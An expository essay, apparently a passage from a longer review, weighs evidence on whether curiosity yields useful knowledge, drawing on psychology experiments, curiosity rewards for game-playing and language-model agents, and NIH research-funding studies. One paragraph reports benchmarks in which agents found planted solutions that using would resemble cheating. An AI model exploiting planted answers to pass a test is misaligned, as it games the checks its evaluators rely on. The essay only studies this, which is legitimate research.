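This is a good objection to treating "a drive for sense-making" as a complete explanation. Murayama and Jach also warn that adding a bonus for a behaviour to a model doesn't explain the behaviour. The reward of w per bit in the example with two tests is such a bonus. The example shows what the reward would do for a short-sighted agent, but it doesn't show where people's curiosity comes from.

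The objection does less to weaken the forecasting argument. Chater and Loewenstein partly explain how the drive works, by proposing a measure of how much sense a person makes of something and a formula for how that affects their feelings. Murayama and Jach also assume, in the process they describe, that information is rewarding in itself. They concede that one could call this a "motivation to seek rewarding information" and that explanations of behaviour can't avoid something of the sort. A built-in reward for gaining knowledge, whatever its use, is most of what the forecasting argument needs. Murayama and Jach add that an evolutionary account can explain why people have a motive but not how it works, and that the two kinds of explanation are compatible.

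Researchers still disagree about whether people have one general drive to understand or several processes that look like one from outside. Comparing people's interest across subjects could help settle this. If there is one drive, people who are unusually keen to make sense of one subject should tend to be keen on others too. In the process Murayama and Jach describe, each answer makes a person want more information of the same sort, so someone could become devoted to railways and indifferent to everything else.

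The evidence so far is mixed. Mercier and colleagues reported an appetite for insight that was consistent across subjects but distinct from other forms of curiosity. In the experiment with painful heat, people's curiosity scores had no clear connection with how much pain they would accept to learn a result. Both findings suggest that wanting to solve a riddle may differ from wanting to know how a lottery turned out.

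Another test would offer people two facts that remove equal amounts of uncertainty, only one of which connects things they already know. Chater and Loewenstein's model predicts that people will prefer the connecting fact. If the reward depends only on how much uncertainty a fact removes, they should like both equally. Murayama and Jach leave open which measure sets the reward, so a preference for the connecting fact wouldn't prove them wrong. But it would show that people want to make sense of what they know as well as get answers, which the lottery experiments can't show.

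### Does curiosity find what is useful?

The best-established benefit of curiosity is that it helps people remember. Kang and colleagues asked 16 students trivia questions and retested the 12 who returned 11 to 16 days later. When students had guessed wrongly, they were more likely to remember the correct answer if they had been curious about it. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* (2022), people recalled 63% of the answers they had been more curious about and 40% of the others.

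People also remember a picture better when it solves a puzzle. After the scans with blurred pictures, Jepma and colleagues unexpectedly asked people to list the objects they had seen. They recalled an average of 10.4 of the 35 clear pictures that revealed what a blurred one showed, compared with 6.1 of the 35 that followed an unrelated blurred picture.

Better memory is valuable only if the things people are curious about are worth remembering. Suppose someone comes across 100 facts that interest them and 100 that don't, and remembers 63% of the first set and 40% of the second, as in the 2022 study. If 1% of the interesting facts and 2% of the others turn out to be useful, they will remember 0.63 useful facts from the first set and 0.80 from the second. Curiosity would have improved their memory for the less useful set. The memory experiments measured only how much people remembered, so this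 remains possible.

Following learning progress is a slightly better sign, because knowledge that nobody can acquire is useless. But it rules out only what a person can't learn, and people can learn useless things, such as what imaginary monsters eat.

There is also direct evidence that an appetite for the new can cost people money. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that paid out 50% of the time or a new one that paid out 20% of the time. Although their earlier experience favored the familiar option, they chose the new one in more than 40% of trials. At that rate, they gave up at least 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of a prize per trial, or about a quarter of what they could have won. Some exploration would have made sense if the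 new option might have been better and there was time to benefit, but this much is harder to reconcile with Dubey's proposal that people are curious about whatever most increases the usefulness of their knowledge.

Laboratory tasks may make curiosity look less useful than it is, because researchers deliberately remove its benefits. A wild starling that learns early where food will appear can usually act on that information. Bennett and colleagues suggest that valuing information for its own sake may help in real environments because it encourages exploration. *Causality in the human niche* suggests that understanding in particular might be useful later, because knowing how a bicycle's chain and gears work can also help someone understand a clock. Both explanations are plausible, but neither measures how often curiosity benefits people.

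Curiosity is widespread, which is some evidence that it helped the ancestors of people and other animals. Natural selection would tend to remove a habit that used time and energy but brought no benefit. But curiosity could have spread because it helped animals find nearby food and avoid nearby danger, and good forecasting might have helped them just as much. Its survival doesn't show that it was good at finding knowledge whose use nobody could foresee.

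The experiments therefore don't establish that the human drive picks out knowledge that later proves useful. That would take a study lasting years. Researchers could ask people how curious they were about a range of subjects and how useful they expected each to be, then randomly assign them to study some of those subjects and not others. Years later, they would compare the benefits of each subject with the hours spent on it. If curiosity predicted which subjects had been worth the time better than people's own forecasts did, the drive would serve the purpose that Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein propose for it. If curiosity predicted nothing beyond those forecasts, people could have chosen just as well without it.

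## What have experiments with artificial learners shown?

Engineers can train two artificial learners that differ only in whether they are rewarded for curiosity, and compare how well they do. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they can't switch their curiosity off. Most of the early experiments used video games, where the score makes agents easy to compare.

### A reward for surprise

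Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding learning progress, but Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, pointed out that nobody knew a practical way to compute it. They rewarded prediction error instead and changed what the agent had to predict.

Their example of the difficulty is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it tries to predict every dot of the picture, it will never get the leaves right, so it will earn a reward for watching them indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, a set of neural networks added to the agent, is meant to ignore such things. It works in four steps:

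1. The agent sees the screen, presses a button and sees the screen again.
2. One network turns each picture into a summary, which is a list of numbers, and guesses from the two summaries which button the agent pressed. Training improves these guesses, so the summaries come to include whatever the agent's actions affect. Leaves in a breeze don't help with the guess, so the network has no reason to include them.
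3. Another network takes the first summary and the button, and predicts the second summary.
4. The agent receives a reward that grows with the error in this prediction.

The reward is:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the program squares the difference between each pair of numbers and adds up the results. The constant η scales the reward. The real summaries had 288 numbers, but suppose a summary had only two, a character's horizontal position and height. The character is at (3, 0), the agent presses "jump", and the network predicts (3, 2). But the character hits a brick and reaches only (3, 1). The squared differences add up to 1, so if η is 1, the reward is 0.5. After a few more jumps under bricks, the network might predict (3, 1.2), and the reward would fall to 0.02.

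Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze based on the game Doom, where the agent's only outside reward was for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, those with the module learned to find it in every run, and those without the module never did. From 350 steps away, agents with the module succeeded in two-thirds of the runs and ordinary agents in none. There were only three runs of each kind, but the difference is large. The module still worked when random static covered 40% of the picture. Agents that received random numbers as a reward never found the vest, so the extra reward had to depend on what the agent saw.

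In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for surprise learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying stopped it from seeing new things. It never got past a pit that required a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses. A reward for surprise can only draw an agent back to the kinds of places where it has already been surprised, and this agent had never seen anything beyond the pit.

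### Playing on curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing the agents the score. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

Agents with summaries like Pathak and colleagues' outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. An agent playing 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once reached 11 levels. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies eventually grew so long that the game program broke down.

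These results are impressive for agents that never saw a score, but games suit agents that seek novelty. Designers put new scenery and enemies beyond each obstacle so that players will want to continue, and dying often returns players to places they have already seen. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is why seeking novelty often leads to a high score. Someone studying accountancy, by contrast, may make steady progress through hundreds of pages that look much the same.

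Even in games, curiosity does not always lead to high scores. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random players.

Burda and colleagues saw no sign that randomness was trapping their agents in the games, so they built a test for this. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and let the agents switch it to a random channel. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

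The agent's actions didn't affect the static in the Doom maze, so the static didn't cause this problem. The television changes when the agent presses a button, so the image on the screen helps a network infer which button was pressed. The module therefore protects an agent only from noise it can't influence.

### Gains that did not spread

Whether curiosity improves an agent that already learns from the score is a harder test than whether it beats a random player. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, ran this test on 60 Atari games by adding four bonuses to the same learning program, Rainbow. Two bonuses were versions of a novelty count, and the other two, including Pathak and colleagues' module, were based on prediction error. The comparison agent explored by occasionally making a random move, a method called epsilon-greedy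 exploration.

Engineers had often tested such bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure hunt in which points are rare. Three of the four bonuses raised the score there to nearly 5,000, far above the comparison agent's score. But on six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, Taïga and colleagues found no visible benefit, and random moves did clearly better on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt on about as many.

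These are some of the scores a quarter of the way through training, after 50 million frames of play:

| Game | Random moves only | Curiosity module | Novelty count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 1,161 | 2,550 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 951 | 636 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,118 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 3,332 | 19,228 |
| Robotank | 62 | 61 | 5 |

The researchers had set the strength of each bonus to suit Montezuma's Revenge, which might have hurt results on the other games. But when they tuned two of the bonuses on five easier games instead, the overall result was the same. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help on the hard games either, except with one bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

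Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may have made the bonuses redundant. Rainbow stores its experiences and can replay important ones more often, so it may learn from a rare success without a bonus drawing it back to the same place. Sorg and colleagues' bird likewise gained nothing from an added reward once it could plan far enough ahead. In Taïga and colleagues' tests, the most consistent improvement came from a method that uses no bonus and instead varies the agent's behaviour by adding random noise inside its network.

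This is strong evidence against adding a reward for novelty or surprise to every agent. It is weaker evidence against a drive for sense-making, because none of the four bonuses measured how much the agent's understanding had improved.

### What do language-model agents lack?

Language models now do much of the work that engineers once built game-playing agents to do, such as searching websites, writing programs and running experiments. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that agents built on these models still lack curiosity. After training, a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed. Its answers vary because the program picks words partly at random, or because the model is given different text. According to the paper, such agents "explore stochastically", meaning they try varied things without improving their model of the world.

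The paper illustrates the difference with two agents studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. The other predicts what each possible experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, runs the experiment that would best distinguish the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The paper calls only the second agent curious.

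It also requires a curious agent to keep what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of its context, the text that a model can consider at one time. A memory of past attempts isn't enough if the agent never uses it to predict what will happen. For fully open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose its own subject. AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs through repeated trials, does impressive work but doesn't meet this standard, because people set its problems.

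*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* presents no new experiments. As evidence that agents neglect what they find, it cites *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests with complete solutions planted where agents would find them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In more than 90% of AppWorld attempts, agents saw a note saying that a certain command would return the whole answer, but they used it in fewer than 7%.

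Agents that discover a planted solution but don't use it are failing to follow up a surprise, although they might also leave it alone because using it looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues found that the settings in which agents used the planted solutions most also gave the best results on the ordinary versions of the tasks. That suggests the tests measure something useful, but even in the best settings, agents left most of the solutions they discovered unused.

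The claim that agents merely vary their behaviour at random is too strong as a description of what the strongest models do. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which would be hard to do by testing hypotheses in arbitrary order. Models can also improve their predictions using what they read in their context. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* accepts this but argues that the improvement is lost when the context is gone, and that the agent doesn't choose its actions in order to improve its predictions.

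The paper suggests testing that last point by giving an agent a choice between actions that serve its task about equally well but differ in how much it would learn from them. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when engineers remove its reward for learning. If the preference remained, it would have to come from something else, such as a learned rule that information tends to be useful.

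### Curiosity rewards in language-model training

Engineers have also added rewards for curiosity to the training of language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems with and without such a bonus. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers. The bonus was larger when the model's answer was one it had been unlikely to give:

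bonus = −(1/T) × Σₜ log(probability of word t)

T is the length of the answer, and the "words" are tokens. An unusual correct answer therefore gets a larger reward than a familiar one, and a confident mistake gets a smaller reward than a hesitant one. To stop the model from producing nonsense for the sake of surprise, Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness.

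Over four sets of problems, the model's average score was 48.2 without the bonus and 50.6 with it. Nearly all of the gain came on the harder sets. On an easier set called MATH, the score rose only from 87.3 to 87.7. The timing of the bonus mattered a great deal:

| How the bonus changed during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Fell steadily | 48.7 |
| Fell along a smooth curve | 49.7 |
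| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

A bonus that never faded worked no better than having no bonus. One reason to expect this, from Lidayan and colleagues' work on rewards that the agent later gives back, is that a permanent reward can change which policy is best. A bonus that helps a learner early on may get in its way once it should be settling on good answers.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* objects that this bonus measures only how improbable the model's words are by its own estimate, and involves no prediction about the world. The objection is sound. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding variety can improve training, but it provides little evidence about rewarding understanding.

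The size of the bonus also mattered in other studies. *ExTra* (2026) rewarded a language model for solutions that differed in meaning from its other solutions. A moderate reward improved the results, but one five times as large made them substantially worse. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trained agents that work from images, the best weight for curiosity was between 0.1 and 0.3. The size mattered less in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), on one simulated chemistry task that involved mixing paints. Halving or doubling the bonus, or replacing it with a different kind, hardly changed the agent's final performance, but removing it made that performance worse.

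A larger obstacle is deciding what should count as new. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. A paraphrase can also look new without containing a new idea. In *ExTra*, a reward for new meanings did better than one for new wording, especially when the model had sixteen attempts at each problem.

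Rewarding learning progress would avoid much of this trouble. An engineer can try to measure it in a language model without retraining, by showing the model an observation and checking whether its predictions improve. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that this method doesn't work in general. When an agent's actions affect what happens next, a reward based on the model's prediction errors either is distorted by something other than learning or can't be calculated from those errors. The method does work when each observation stands alone, as when a program chooses which examples to ask a person to label. The practical difficulty that led Pathak and colleagues to reward prediction error in 2017 therefore remains in many cases where an agent has to explore.

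### Exploring before the task is known

Most of these experiments compare an agent that has an added reward with the same agent without it, not with an agent that carefully estimates what information is worth. Many of the agents plan poorly, so a gain may only show that the added reward made up for weak planning. Rentschler and Roberts found that an agent can learn to explore from the task's reward alone.

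The task also usually stays the same throughout training, but the forecasting argument is about knowledge an agent acquires before anyone knows how it will be used. To test that argument, researchers have to let an agent explore before they reveal the task.

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett, and later Edward Tolman, let rats wander through mazes that contained no food. When they added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly, which showed that the rats had been learning the layout all along. Tolman called this latent learning.

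Pathak and colleagues ran a similar test in Doom. They trained an agent on one map with curiosity as its only reward, then moved it to another map with different walls and asked it to find a vest. This agent learned faster and ended with a higher score than one that started on the new map with both curiosity and the reward for the vest. Exploring without a goal had taught it skills it could use elsewhere, such as walking down corridors without getting stuck.

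Curiosity could also undo what an agent had learned. An agent trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further practice. After more training on the third level with curiosity as its only reward, it averaged 98. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, and once everything before that point was familiar, it received almost no reward and its skills slowly decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

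*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a standard test with three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent first controls one of them for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a task such as standing, running or reaching for a corner. Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards on twelve tasks. The agents trained with these rewards made progress but didn't solve the test.

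No single reward was best for every type of robot. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) found that rewards for prediction error and for varied experience worked better for the walker and the four-legged robot, while random actions and rewards for learning distinct skills worked better for the arm. Choosing the right reward in advance would therefore require some idea of what the agent would have to do later.

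These tests bear more directly on the forecasting argument than the game scores do, but the later tasks were always close to what the agent had explored. Every task for the walker requires control of the same legs, so almost anything it learns about them is likely to help. A history of Venice is not so obviously connected to a business deal twenty years later. The agents also had nothing else to do while they explored, whereas a person who reads about Venice loses time they could use for a known goal. A fair test would have to count that loss.

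Some evidence also comes from language models. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models answer mathematics problems and trained each model to make its own answers more likely, without checking whether the answers were correct. They then switched to rewarding correct answers. These models ended with average scores 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models rewarded this way throughout.

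Xiong and colleagues compare this to Tolman's rats, but the resemblance is loose. A rat in an empty maze discovers where the passages lead, whereas these models practised giving answers they already tended to give. They also practised on the kind of problem they later had to solve, so the experiment doesn't test whether knowledge helps with an unexpected task.

Agents that explore an unfamiliar place before they receive a task are a better comparison. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put language-model agents in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, and gave them up to 100 steps to look around. They measured exploration by the share of a prepared list of facts that an agent discovered, such as which rooms it could enter and which objects it could use:

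coverage = facts discovered / facts on the list

Agents trained only to complete tasks explored narrowly and often returned to the same few places. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports a related effect in puzzles unfamiliar to the model. Training on the task's reward slightly improved the model's most likely attempt, but made it less likely that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

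Ye and colleagues alternated between rewarding agents for completing tasks and rewarding them for how much they explored. These agents explored more widely and did substantially better at their tasks. They improved further when they could explore a place first, write a summary of what they found, and consult it once they knew the task.

This is good evidence that agents can benefit from learning about a place before they know what they will have to do there, and that training on tasks alone doesn't reliably teach them to do this. But it doesn't test a drive to understand, because the reward depended on the researchers' list of things a competent explorer should find. The researchers had already predicted, in part, what would be useful for the agent to know.

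## Does learning without a foreseeable use pay off in research and education?

Governments have funded research with no stated use for decades, which provides a much longer test of learning before the task is known. Patent records show where some of that research ended up.

In *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein compare the drive to understand to a research subsidy. Governments pay for universities and laboratories because private companies invest too little in knowledge, and the drive makes up for a similar shortfall in a person's mind. Nobody can predict which knowledge will solve which problem, so they recommend investing broadly in both cases. They also think close planning can defeat itself. Scientists who must justify every project lose research time to grant applications, much as a person who tried to forecast the value of every book would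 have less time to read.

### Why companies invest too little

The economic theory behind these subsidies comes mainly from two papers, Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Basic research seeks understanding without a specific application in mind, while applied research tries to meet a known need. Nelson observed that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields. The laser, for instance, has been used in printers, bar code scanners, eye surgery and DVD players, and few companies work in all of those fields.

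Arrow gives three reasons why companies invest too little in research. First, research is risky, and insurance can't remove the risk, because an inventor insured against failure has less reason to succeed. Second, other people can use a discovery without paying for it. If a company's tests show that a metal resists heat, its rivals can use the metal too, and another inventor may take the result as a hint to test similar metals. No workable patent law could charge everyone who benefits. Third, a company pays for a discovery once, however many people use it, so society gains most when everyone can use it free, but then the company earns nothing back. Arrow expects the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose results mostly feed into more research.

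### Benefits to others and benefits to oneself

A subsidy and a drive can change a decision in the same way for different reasons. Suppose a company is considering a research project and a person is considering a course of study:

| | Company | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit to the investor | 6 | 15 |
| Benefit to others | 9 | 0 |
| Benefit to itself that the investor foresees | 6 | 6 |
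| Decision without help | Refuses | Refuses |
| Decision with an added reward of 5 | Invests | Invests |
| Decision with a perfect forecast and no reward | Refuses | Invests |

The company refuses because most of the benefit would go to others, and it would refuse even if it knew exactly what the project would produce. The person refuses only because they can't foresee most of what they would gain. The standard case for subsidies would therefore hold even if research never produced surprises, so it doesn't support the claim that a person who pursues only their own goals would learn too little. It also can't explain how the drive to understand evolved, since natural selection wouldn't normally favour an urge that took time and energy but mainly benefited unrelated strangers.

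The same distinction matters when judging examples. If a scientist's curiosity leads to a drug that saves thousands of people, that is a good reason for a government to fund curiosity, but only weak evidence that curiosity made the scientist better off.

Some of Arrow's remarks come closer to the forecasting argument. Arrow points out that a buyer can't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, at which point they no longer need to buy it. A buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past, a shortcut much like the learned rule that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Arrow also thinks people are likely to underestimate how useful information will be for further research, because that use is so conjectural. This would be true even of a lone researcher who kept every benefit, but Arrow offers no measurements to support the claim.

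Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, says that both early papers treated uncertainty too neatly by assuming that companies could list every possible outcome and give each a probability. In many real cases, the people involved never imagined the path that events took, so they couldn't have given it a probability. Individual learning is unpredictable in the same way, since someone deciding whether to read a history of Venice can't list everything it might lead to. The usual argument for subsidizing research doesn't depend on this unpredictability, though.

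### Companies that pay for basic research

Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, used data on French companies from 2000 to 2006 to estimate how much of the benefit of basic research companies fail to capture. Companies active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research spending to basic research, as expected if they had more uses for the results. The researchers fitted a model of the economy to this pattern and to patent citations, and estimated that companies don't take into account 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. In the model, companies did too little basic research and too much applied research, and the best policy subsidised basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%.

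These companies paid for basic research when they could expect to use it, even though they weren't curious. Nelson's 1959 paper gives the example of Du Pont, which employed the chemist Wallace Carothers to study long-chain molecules with no particular product in view, because it believed that any breakthrough in such a new field would probably be worth something. The work led to nylon. Du Pont couldn't have forecast nylon, but a sensible expectation about this type of research was enough reason to fund it, and a purely goal-directed agent could have had the same expectation.

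### How often does research find a use?

The best records come from medicine. Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, traced 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. They looked for patents that acknowledged a grant directly, and for patents that cited an article the grant had paid for:

| Link between grant and patent | Any life-science patent | Patent on an approved drug |
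|---|---|---|
| Patent acknowledges the grant | 8.4% of grants | Under 1% |
| Patent cites an article from the grant | 31% | 5% |

Most of the links were therefore indirect, through companies that built on published work. Whether a grant was aimed at a disease made little difference: private patents cited research from 35% of disease-targeted grants and 30% of the others. The rates were also almost identical for grants that funded research on patients and those that funded other research, though the other research kept gaining links to approved drugs after the patient research had levelled off. That fits the idea that the benefits of basic research take longer to arrive.

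These results are good evidence that research can be useful without aiming at a practical problem. They count equally against the view that undirected research does much better, since Li and colleagues found little sign of that.

Patent citations are a rough measure of usefulness, because companies cite articles partly for legal reasons and an article can influence a drug through later articles without appearing in the patent. The figures also count grants, not dollars. More importantly, a panel of experts had approved every grant in the sample, and all the grants came from a health agency. Nelson notes in a later paper that most modern research, including university research, is in fields defined by a practical purpose, such as oncology or computer science. The NIH figures therefore show what happens when scientists seek understanding within a field already known to be useful, and are a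 poor guide to the value of studying whatever happens to be interesting.

### Money that arrives by luck

A simple count also can't show what the money caused, because funders may favour subjects that are about to produce new drugs anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in the NIH's rules.

A committee of specialists, in cell signalling for example, ranks applications that concern many different diseases. The cancer institute then funds the cancer applications from all the committees in order of rank until its budget runs out. Whether it funds a cell-signalling application can therefore depend on how other committees ranked their cancer applications. As a result, two research areas with equally good applications may receive different amounts of money. Azoulay and colleagues compared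 areas that looked alike in quality but received different amounts for this reason.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is some of the best evidence that research has uses beyond its original purpose. Some of those uses may have been foreseeable, though, since a biologist studying how cells signal to one another may expect the work to matter for several diseases.

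The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, argues that federal funding displaced private money that would have been better spent, and that mission-driven research would have improved health more than basic research did. Azoulay and colleagues counted private patents in each affected area whether or not they cited NIH work, so any displacement within the area would have lowered their figure, but they still found an increase. They didn't compare basic research with a mission of equal cost, so the second claim remains open. Their patent count also doesn't show whether 2.3 patents are worth $10 million.

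### Can reviewers predict what will succeed?

If experts could reliably pick the projects that will turn out well, there would be less need to fund research broadly. Li and Agha (2015), in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, compared reviewers' scores with the later results of more than 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The link remained after they accounted for applicants' publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so reviewers seemed to learn something from the proposals themselves.

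*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) re-examined the 102,740 grants in the same data with percentile scores of 20 or better, and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive projects from less productive ones. The paper also cites a study of 1,492 grants from the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that found no correlation between scores and productivity.

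The two analyses are compatible, because reviewers may be able to tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one without being able to predict which of two strong proposals will do better. Both analyses cover only funded grants, since rejected projects usually have no results to compare. Any skill reviewers have at spotting hopeless ideas would therefore hardly appear in the data.

In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes a 2025 study conducted with three co-authors. They identified the lowest-ranked 40% of grants funded between 1980 and 2007, which a smaller budget would have eliminated, and looked for citations to the resulting research in the patents of 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 59.4% of the drugs had a patent that cited NIH-funded research, and 51.4% had one that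 cited research from the low-ranked grants. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that the drugs linked to these grants were no less valuable than the others.

The 51.4% can't show whether reviewers ranked the grants well, because a drug whose patents cite several articles is likely to have one from a low-ranked grant among them by chance. Among drugs whose patents cited any NIH research, about 87% had patents that cited some from a low-ranked grant. If such grants produced 40% of all useful articles, four citations chosen at random would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of including at least one of those articles. If low-ranked grants were only half as productive, and so produced a quarter of the useful articles, seven citations would give the same chance. By a stricter count, 11.7% of drugs had patents that drew at least a quarter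 of their citations from low-ranked grants.

The direct links are more informative. Forty drugs had patents that acknowledged NIH support, and for 14 of them (35%) that support included a low-ranked grant. This is close to the 40% expected if the rankings had no predictive value, but forty drugs are too few to rule out a moderate difference in quality.

Reviewers may also be least reliable on unusual ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and that novel proposals are less likely to please every reviewer. An idea that scores 10, 10 and 4 will lose to one that scores 8.5 three times, even though two experts thought it outstanding. Averaging therefore resembles the bias in the forecasting argument, because it undervalues the projects whose benefits are hardest to see. But the remedy could be to combine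 forecasts better rather than to stop forecasting.

The studies suggest that funders can use rough forecasts to reject some weak projects, but gain little from ranking the rest more finely and may do better to spread their money among them. Similarly, a learner could rule out subjects that look hopeless and follow their curiosity among the rest.

### Freedom and missions

Funders also differ in how much freedom they give scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists experiment freely. NIH grants had short review cycles and predefined deliverables, and scientists who failed had trouble renewing them.

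The researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists whose careers resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and then compared how each group's work changed over time. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

The main worry is selection. The institute chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and it may have noticed promise that doesn't show in a publication record. If so, some of them would have done better anyway. The comparison also can't separate the effect of freedom from that of patience, because the institute offers both. A scientist who cared only about career success would have good reason to take more risks under a funder that forgives early failures. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of long deadlines than for the value of curiosity, and it measures success by the impact of articles,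 not by practical use.

Mission-directed research has also succeeded. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's history of medical research funding, describes the American programme of the Second World War, which managed research from the top to solve specific problems quickly. The programme helped bring about the mass production of penicillin, new malaria treatments and blood substitutes. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wider wartime research effort, nevertheless argued in 1945 for funding basic research with little political interference, because many wartime advances had relied on pre-war basic research. Cassius Van Slyke, the first head of the NIH's grants programme, added that the rush had forced scientists to leave promising side questions unexplored.

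If Bush was right, a mission works well when the necessary understanding already exists, and somebody has to build that understanding before anyone knows what the mission will be. This is the closest the history of research comes to supporting the forecasting argument, but it relies on selected successes. Bush also didn't think more spending on research was always better. By 1963 he was warning Congress that if the country spent enough on research, some of the money would inevitably go to trivial work.

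### A broad education

Wojtowicz and colleagues also compare the drive to a good teacher. Children who complain that their lessons are useless can't judge which ones will matter, because they don't know what adult life is like. Schools therefore teach a bit of everything at first and let students specialise as their interests and plans become clearer. Arrow recommends a similar approach to research, starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as results come in.

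This comparison fits the drive better than the subsidy does, because the benefit goes largely to the student who failed to foresee it. But it has a different weakness, which is that the adults who design a curriculum use their own experience to forecast what the child will need. A curriculum therefore shows that following someone with better foresight can help, not that foresight is unnecessary. Schools also have to make many children learn algebra, and fewer would need to be made to if curiosity reliably led children to whatever would later be useful.

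Wojtowicz and colleagues give no measurements of how students fare after broad and narrow schooling. Comparing the two groups' later earnings wouldn't be enough, because students who choose general courses may differ in ability and family background from those who train for a trade. Assigning places by lottery could deal with that problem, but the results would show only whether a broad curriculum is worth the time it takes, not whether children left to follow their curiosity would choose one.

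## When does the drive mislead?

Following curiosity can lead a learner to false beliefs as well as useless knowledge. The drive for sense-making rewards people when something seems to make sense, and a mistaken explanation can feel as satisfying as a true one. In *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein point out that hunger can also go wrong, since a starving person with unlimited food will eat until they are sick, or even die. They think conspiracy theories, such as those that led many people to refuse COVID-19 vaccines, come from a similar excess. Their most extreme example is delusional schizophrenia, in which people find too much coherence in inconclusive information and dismiss contrary evidence. They add that a tendency to believe conspiracy theories is related to milder traits of the same kind.

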